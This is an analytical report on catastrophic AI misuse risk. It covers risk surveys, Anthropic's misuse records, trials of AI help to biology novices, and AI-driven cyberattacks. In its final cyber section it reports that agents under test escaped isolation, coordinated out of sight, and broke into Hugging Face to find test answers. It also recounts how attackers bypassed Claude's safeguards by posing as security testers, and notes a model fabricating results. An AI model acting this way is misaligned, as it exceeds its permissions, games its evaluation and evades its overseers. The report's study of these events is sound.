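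Axios reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". This is misleading because the survey's definition of catastrophe also covers financial and intangible harm, and the study gives no separate probability for a million deaths. Axios also said five risks stood out for their probability, but these were the five with the highest average severity. One of them, false information, had a 12.8% probability of catastrophe, compared with about 17% for AI misalignment, which wasn't among the five.

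Even the correct figures warrant caution, because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried, and the panellists rated only the risks they specialise in. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these aren't directly comparable because they are for a far more extreme outcome, such as 800 million deaths.

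The survey also can't settle the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, because it puts biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons in one category. That category covers everything from a government's weapons programme to a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot. The survey is evidence that many specialists take these risks seriously as a group, but it doesn't show which of them worries specialists most.

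### Why one ranking puts war first

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, instead ranks war as the biggest threat among the ways human decisions about very advanced AI could lead to extinction or something equally bad. Martin's reasons are that war has often made new technologies destructive and that there are clear ways it could cause enormous damage. AI could speed up weapons development, make countries believe that the winner of an AI race will take everything, or undermine nuclear deterrence through a miscalculation.

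Martin rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility. He considers a stable global dictatorship less plausible, though potentially almost as severe. He calls a third category "decay" and rates it as highly plausible but less likely to end civilisation. It includes failing infrastructure, social breakdown, and terrorists with powerful new weapons.

The evidence behind this ranking is thin. Martin says his scores come from initial intuition and judgement. He drew his scenarios partly from a 2019 survey in which researchers reported a median confidence of only 2 out of 7 in their own estimates.

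His ranking is also compatible with much of what the developers say. Among particular weapons, he thinks biological weapons and cyberattacks are the most concerning in the near term, because they depend heavily on software and AI lowers the barriers to getting them. He expects autonomous drones and automated military command to become dangerous later. He ranks war first because he considers everything people might do with advanced AI, including governments that build their own systems. A developer deciding how to limit its product has more reason to focus on what a customer could do with it.

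### What have people actually done with AI models?

These rankings can be checked against records of real misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It divides the cases into seven areas, including illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival model.

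| Area | What Anthropic found | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Suspected state hackers, extortionists and a lone political activist used Claude to break into organisations | Large thefts, including over 300,000 national identity records in one case |
| Influence operations | Nine campaigns, one of which ran about 70 fake news sites | Most content reached few real people; state media gave some of it a wide audience |
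| Surveillance | Mostly state-aligned users profiled dissidents, religious leaders and minorities | One user produced guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control" |
| Scams and fraud | An app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps | At least 25,000 people talked to them within two weeks |
| Biological misuse | Five cases of dual-use research on viruses, venoms and toxins | Help with grant applications, study design and data analysis |
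| Conventional weapons | Six cases in China, Russia and Yemen | A group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Distillation | Campaigns by seven Chinese AI labs | More than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba in three months |

The people involved used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos class, its most capable models. Those models have stronger safeguards, which may have worked, but misusers may instead have preferred easier options, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

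The cyber cases caused serious harm, but nothing close to a catastrophe. One criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim, far below even California's billion-dollar threshold. The attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and AI let them work faster and attack more targets. The most obvious potential for physical harm was at an energy company, where the intruders claimed they could control the current in customers' electric-car chargers.

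The biological cases are even further from a mass-casualty attack, and may not be misuse, since Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The research aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern are getting around its access controls, not that an attack made easier by Claude is imminent.

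The weapons cases involved clearer intent. Russian freelancers designed a swarm of explosive drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They got as far as simulations and tests on real circuit boards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes conventional weapons or surveillance on its main list of catastrophic risks. Yet recorded cases of both involve state-linked users who have the money and organisation to continue without Claude.

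The record shows far more harm from cyberattacks than from biology, which is almost the reverse of Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic ranks pathogens first because one successful attack could kill millions, and eight months without an attack is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a century. But the record strengthens the case for tracking cyberattacks, because it shows that people want to misuse AI in this way and that the models help them.

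The record is also incomplete, because Anthropic can see only what happens on its own services and chose these cases for being notable or novel. It notes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, while skilled ones can make each request look like legitimate research. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive research. If a similar programme used an AI model today, many of its scientists might sincerely describe their requests as ordinary science.

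## How much does AI help someone trying to make a biological weapon?

AI models now clearly help people answer difficult biology questions and plan biological work. There is much less evidence that they help beginners carry out that work in a laboratory, and the largest study of this used models from mid-2025.

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it and release it, all without getting caught. Choosing an agent and planning its release mostly take knowledge. Obtaining it depends on access to materials and on how carefully suppliers check their customers. Production takes equipment and hands-on skill, and keeping the project secret takes organisation. An attacker who wants a new agent also has to do original research, which often fails even in good laboratories. AI models mainly supply knowledge, so their effect depends on how often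 a lack of knowledge stops people.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they study substitutes.

| Evidence | How it works | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers questions written by experts | Whether the model knows what specialists know | Whether a user could ask the right questions and apply the answers |
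| Agent task | A model does a long piece of computer work, such as a design | Whether it can do desk-based steps by itself | Whether the design would work |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they get | How the model compares with a human adviser | How much a beginner would get out of it |
| Planning trial | People write a plan with or without the model, and experts grade it | Whether the model improves plans | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
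| Laboratory trial | Beginners do harmless versions of the work with or without the model | Whether advice leads to physical results | What a determined attacker could do with a newer model |

Only laboratory trials test hands-on skill, but few are run because they are slow and expensive, whereas Anthropic repeats the same knowledge tests for one model after another.

### Written questions and computer tasks

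On written questions, models overtook human specialists in 2025. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. On the same test, Anthropic reports a score of 0.56 for Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, against an expert average of 0.22. (Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5, but Fable has extra safeguards for the general public.)

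Scores on this test have hardly moved since. Mythos 5.1, the September model, got 0.58 on an updated version of the test, and Mythos 5 got 0.59. Scores this close can't show whether the newer model is more dangerous.

Agent tasks also have problems. In one pair of tasks, a model has to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task but only 0.77 on the other, slightly worse than an older model. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme gives credit for. In another task, a model has to design DNA that could form a dangerous virus but would get past the companies that screen orders. Mythos 5 succeeded for two of ten pathogens and Mythos 5.1 for one. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design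 would work in a living cell.

A task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics is a better measure of research ability. The model gets measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts how others will perform and designs better ones. The sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Fifty-seven leading specialists from the US job market have done the same task, and Mythos 5 beat at least 90% of them at prediction. One of its eight attempts also produced a better design than any of the specialists did. Anthropic regards this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

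An attacker also has to get the knowledge out of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with 57 beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Most of the researchers came from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets where the two were compared.

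This is a large effect, but the study has weaknesses that make the size of the effect less certain. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems, which made up most of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some of the beginners had experience testing language models, which most people don't.

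The models often did better alone than the beginners did with the models' help. This suggests that the beginners used the models poorly, for example by ignoring good advice or asking poor questions. The effect could therefore grow without any improvement in the models' knowledge, because people get better at using them or because agents need less guidance. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

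### Can a model improve an attacker's plan?

Anthropic ran its best-known planning trial in 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The second group's score was 2.53 times as high, a little under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, and every plan still contained critical failures.

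A plan can earn most of the marks and still be useless because one essential step is wrong, so a score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. Earlier trials like this one were also very small, typically with 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. With so few people, one or two unusually good plans could have pushed the ratio past the threshold. Zhang and colleagues say the uplift in these trials was nonetheless one reason Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

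Participants in the June 2026 trial of Mythos 5 were more skilled. Each of the five teams had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and someone very good at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least at acquisition and production, where materials and hands-on skill matter most. All five chose the same general class of agent, and experts again found critical gaps in every plan.

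A year of progress may still have made a difference that these results don't show. The two trials used different people and different tasks, and Anthropic mentions an internet-only group only for a parallel chemistry trial, so there is no ratio to compare with the 2.53. Checking whether a plan has any critical gap is also a coarse measure, since a plan with one gap and a plan with ten both fail.

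### What beginners managed in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

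The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

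The main result was the share of people who finished all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) finished all three, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%).

The trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

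Most other measures favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider, at 80% against 63%, and was significant. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Active Site, the research group that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

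Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore slightly lower a beginner's chances or more than double them, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely for these models and users. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

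Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor, such as sterile technique and how to tell whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the trial's internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so people may be able to learn some of this knowledge from videos.

Assembling DNA proved much harder, partly because participants had to identify the right DNA fragments and materials, and the models often gave them the wrong ones. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones. The models made these mistakes on a task done on a screen, whereas sceptics usually expect manual skill to be the obstacle. A more accurate model could plausibly remove this part of the difficulty without teaching anyone manual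 skill.

### Why do the trials disagree?

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the studies by Zhang and Hong the most rigorous empirical tests yet of AI's biological risks. Both studies gave beginners many of the same models, but one found a fourfold improvement and the other found almost none.

| Trial | Measure | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
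|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 trial of Opus 4 | Score for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | Varied by problem set | Varied by problem set | 4.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. When a model answers a written question correctly, the participant only has to copy the answer down, while a participant in a laboratory has to understand it, carry it out with the right materials and notice when something has gone wrong. A wrong answer may also ruin a week's work in a laboratory, whereas on a test it loses a few marks.

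Beginners are also bad at noticing a model's mistakes. They may not recognize an implausible number that an expert would check. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason why models that do well on tests written by experts help beginners less than people expect. In their trial, people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. A model can often diagnose a problem faster from a photograph than from a beginner's description, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

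Measuring uplift as a ratio also affects how large it appears. A model that raises a score from 10% to 40% gives a ratio of 4, and one that raises it from 60% to 90% gives 1.5, though both add 30 points. Fourfold uplift was impossible for growing cells, since more than half of the people without AI succeeded.

### Newer models and more skilled users

Much of the 2026 evidence is about people who already know some biology. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced group produce a novel weapon. In June, it concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up such a group's work and materially increase its chances of success. That is a big change in four months, even though Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 just below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

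The strongest evidence for the change came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the relevant fungus, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams wrote plans that scored higher than all three specialist teams' plans on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

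Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But there were only six teams, and if all of them had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the exercise also can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The 72.5 days are an untested estimate.

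When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical problems the model had missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes. The two exercises suggest that a model can help a competent biologist write plans nearly as good as a specialist's, at least in this field.

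Expert red-teamers have been less impressed. They rate a model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which means it saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4. But the ratings are subjective. Two chemists compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

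The testers repeatedly find that the models propose overcomplicated designs, rarely come up with original ideas, underestimate how errors build up over a long project, and present guesses as confidently as established facts. Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. These faults protect the public less against experts than against beginners.

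Some of the faults may be easy to fix. Anthropic expects that better prompts and software could make the model invent fewer citations and forget fewer requirements during long sessions. It is less clear how to fix poor judgement, which Anthropic considers one of the two main reasons Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, along with weak original thinking.

The latest evidence is about Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released to approved organisations in November, alongside Fable 5.2, a version with biology safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes the results of its planning exercises in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No plan from any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one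 scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the time allowed without the model.

The 15 days can't be compared with the 72.5 days from June because the tasks were different. But much faster work with very low feasibility fits the earlier results. The models are excellent at reading, analysis and drafting, but still bad at identifying which plan will work.

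Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for novel weapons, but he wants to know what result would have put it above. Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes an overall assessment, and he isn't convinced that this method will warn of a sudden jump in danger in advance. His worry is reasonable, because the model's poor judgement may be a bottleneck that hides such a jump until that judgement improves.

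### From trials to real attackers

The laboratory trial made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to buy suspicious materials or hide what they were doing. They did each task separately, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task. Someone who did well in the trial would still be a long way from making a weapon.

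In other ways, the trial made the task harder than it would be for a real attacker. Participants couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. A committed attacker could spend years, pay someone with experience and give the laboratory work to the most talented member of a group. Paid students also have less reason to persist than someone with a cause. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more, since a determined attacker might overcome a lack of skill and then fail to get the materials.

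The models in the trial are also out of date. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released better models by the time the results appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the main weaknesses in the trial. However, members of the public using current models may face classifiers that the participants didn't.

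No trial measures how many people will attempt an attack. Suppose ten groups try over a decade, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success without AI. The chance of at least one success is about 1%. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, the total rises to about 1.4%, and if it multiplies it by 2.6, to about 2.6%. The number of groups and their starting chance are invented, but the example shows that if the risk is small without AI, it would still be small at the top of the trial's range.

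AI might also lead more people to try. If ten more groups made an attempt because the project now seemed manageable, the chance of a success at the 1.4 multiplier would double to about 2.8%. The laboratory trial provides weak evidence for this effect, because people with AI were more likely to start the tasks, though starting a laboratory exercise is very different from deciding to commit mass murder.

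### Does a small effect matter?

Sceptics have a good case against the more alarming claims. The best laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure. All the plans in Anthropic's weapons-planning trials had critical gaps, even those written by skilled people. An attacker would also have to get materials, avoid the police and succeed at many steps in a row. A beginner would probably miss the model's mistakes. On this view, a model's high score on a virology test is little cause for concern, because information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

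People who are more worried reply that a small increase in probability matters when the harm is a pandemic. On that view, even the 0.4 percentage point increase in the example above would be serious, and the laboratory trial can't rule out an effect that large or several times larger.

But the size of the harm alone can't justify restricting AI, because the same reasoning would apply to anything that helps people learn biology. Participants in the trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and hardly anyone wants to restrict videos about growing cells. Special limits on AI are justified only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The evidence that it does is still weak for beginners but stronger for trained biologists, who can spot many of a model's errors and may get help from it that they would otherwise need from a specialist.

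Beginners and capable teams call for different safeguards. If beginners are the main danger, blocking detailed help with known weapons may be enough. If capable teams are the main danger, the worrying requests will look like advanced research, and blocking them will affect many more legitimate scientists. Far fewer people have the relevant training than lack it, but those who have it need much less help.

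Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would do much to settle the dispute about beginners, but the new trial would have to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

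## Could AI agents cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks?

AI agents have already broken into real organisations with little or no human direction. None of these attacks came close to causing a catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether such an attack could. Cyberattacks rarely kill people directly, so mass deaths would probably require several essential services to fail together and stay down. Enormous financial losses seem more plausible.

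### What an agent adds to an attack

Many cyberattacks rely on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone do things the owner didn't mean to allow. Besides finding the flaw, the attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of using it to crash the program or take control of it. Once inside, the attacker has to find the valuable data or equipment, gain the permissions needed to reach it, and avoid being noticed. An agent can help at every stage, and copies of it can work on many targets at once.

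Autonomy has gone further in cyberattacks than in biology, partly because the work happens entirely on computers, with no equivalent of the laboratory steps that most beginners failed in the 2025 trial. An agent also finds out quickly whether an exploit works and can easily try again. Developers also already have good commercial reasons to improve the underlying skill. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributes its model's cyber ability to its general strength in programming and reasoning.

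### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-documented case of a largely automated attack was clearly misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was working for the Chinese state used Claude to spy on organisations. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work by itself.

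That percentage measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. People still chose the targets, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude also sometimes exaggerated or made up results, so the attackers had to check them.

The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by telling it they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. Real security firms run such tests every day, and many of the steps are the same as in a real attack.

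### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

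Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic described some of the flaws in detail, and the model had found nearly all of those without human steering.

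*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports the claim that the model improved on earlier models. The improvement was clearest on simulated multi-step attacks, in which an agent has to work through a whole network. But, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

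### Was Mythos overhyped?

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

The jump in models' ability to exploit software flaws was real. On an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Comparisons that had led some people to think the two models were equally good used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests that both models had almost maxed out.

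It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, though, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already run other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

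In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. This is compatible with most of what Epoch AI found, since the clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, not finding them. But Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging how serious a flaw is, which saves human reviewers time.

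For misuse, the jump in models' ability to exploit flaws matters more than their ability to find them. If several models can find flaws, both attackers and defenders can use those models. But attackers who rely on a flaw need a working exploit, whereas defenders can repair the flaw without one, although an exploit helps prove that the flaw is real.

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker using an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, and this is the first such case the company has found. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding it first.

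### Did anyone intend the Hugging Face attack?

The most capable autonomous attack on record seems to have happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws that an agent has to turn into working exploits. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions, but it tried to isolate them from the internet.

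OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found flaws in a service they were allowed to use for installing software, and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. They then broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied a limited amount of private data.

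Difficult tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents tried increasingly extreme ways to get an answer instead of stopping. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might still achieve the goal, while others refused to take part.

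No human appears to have intended the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In August, OpenAI called the incident evidence that agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written by security officers from many organisations, also concludes that no human directed the attack. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account, but it let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an investigation that included six days at OpenAI, and also call the agents' message board "unsanctioned".

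So the incident was a malfunction, not misuse. But people did set the agents to work on attacking software, and they chose to remove the safeguards. They also had some warning in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and using the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. The people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant that warning was. This case falls somewhere between the two electricity traders in the earlier example, one who never imagined a break-in and one who saw signs of it in the log and understood what the agent was doing.

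Hugging Face, the victim, couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI revealed its role, describes an attacker using an unknown model, and Hugging Face reported the attack to the police. It had to contain the intrusion the same way whether or not someone intended it.

The incident is also relevant to misuse, because people could direct the same skills at targets they choose. The agents of 2026 broke into a technology company through previously unknown flaws with no harmful intention behind them, while the spies of 2025 intended harm but used a model that often made mistakes. OpenAI warns that other people may use similar abilities deliberately as these abilities become more widely available. It also found that its normal instructions and software for customers could make this kind of behaviour more than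 100 times less likely, but someone with full control of a model could leave them out.

Google has had the same problem as OpenAI. In September, it said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test.

### Are defenders keeping up?

Attackers and defenders are both finding and using more security flaws than they did a year ago. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that public records for the year had passed 100,000 flaws by mid-November. Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, Greig (2026) reported in The Record.

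Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, but attacks can still increase as the total grows. Greig reported that, by Google's count, attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that, as of July, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws found by AI. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck said AI was helping research more than exploitation. By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

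Fixing flaws is harder to speed up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
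| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic reported 3,225 of the flaws directly, without outside review, so not every row is a subset of the one above it. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws they knew about.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". It compares 37,966 possible flaws with only 217 fixes, the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public list. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told the maintainers about most of the possible flaws. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the figures also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Some of that work has sped up a lot. Anthropic says one release from the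 security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't think are worth fixing. When Anthropic began a new scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of its first 34 published reports. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Many maintainers are short of time to deal with even accurate reports.

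A fix can also help attackers at first, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows them where the flaw was. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines how AI is changing the pace of this work. In one case, an AI agent run by researchers found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement and five more within a week, Greig reported, so anyone who took two weeks to install the fix was exposed.

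Google expects software to eventually become harder to exploit, once developers use AI to check their code as they write it. But *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) calls the transition a "critical window of risk". Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also predicts a dangerous transition, with better tools helping attackers first and defenders later. Vulnerabilities are repaired slowly, which suggests that this period could last for years, especially for organisations with old equipment.

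### What would it take to cause a catastrophe?

Past cyberattacks have been expensive but not very deadly. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, forced hospitals in England to cancel thousands of appointments. Another attack that year, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies in many countries and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, on computers whose owners hadn't installed the update.

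The NotPetya cyberattack cost ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe, but less than a tenth of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. No cyberattack has killed thousands of people.

A long power cut over a wide area would be the most plausible way to kill that many people. Water companies need electricity to pump and treat water. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, and fuel companies need electricity and working payment systems to deliver it. When a winter storm caused a power crisis in Texas in 2021, water systems also failed, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Most homes had power again within days. A blackout that lasted for weeks and covered several states could kill far more people.

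Deliberately causing a catastrophe through cyberattacks is difficult. Electricity companies use different equipment from one another, and many can switch some of it to manual control. If an attacker only disables software, the outage may end when engineers restart the system, so a long blackout would probably require damaging physical equipment that is slow to replace. Attacking water, hospitals and banks at the same time would mean getting into many more systems without anyone noticing.

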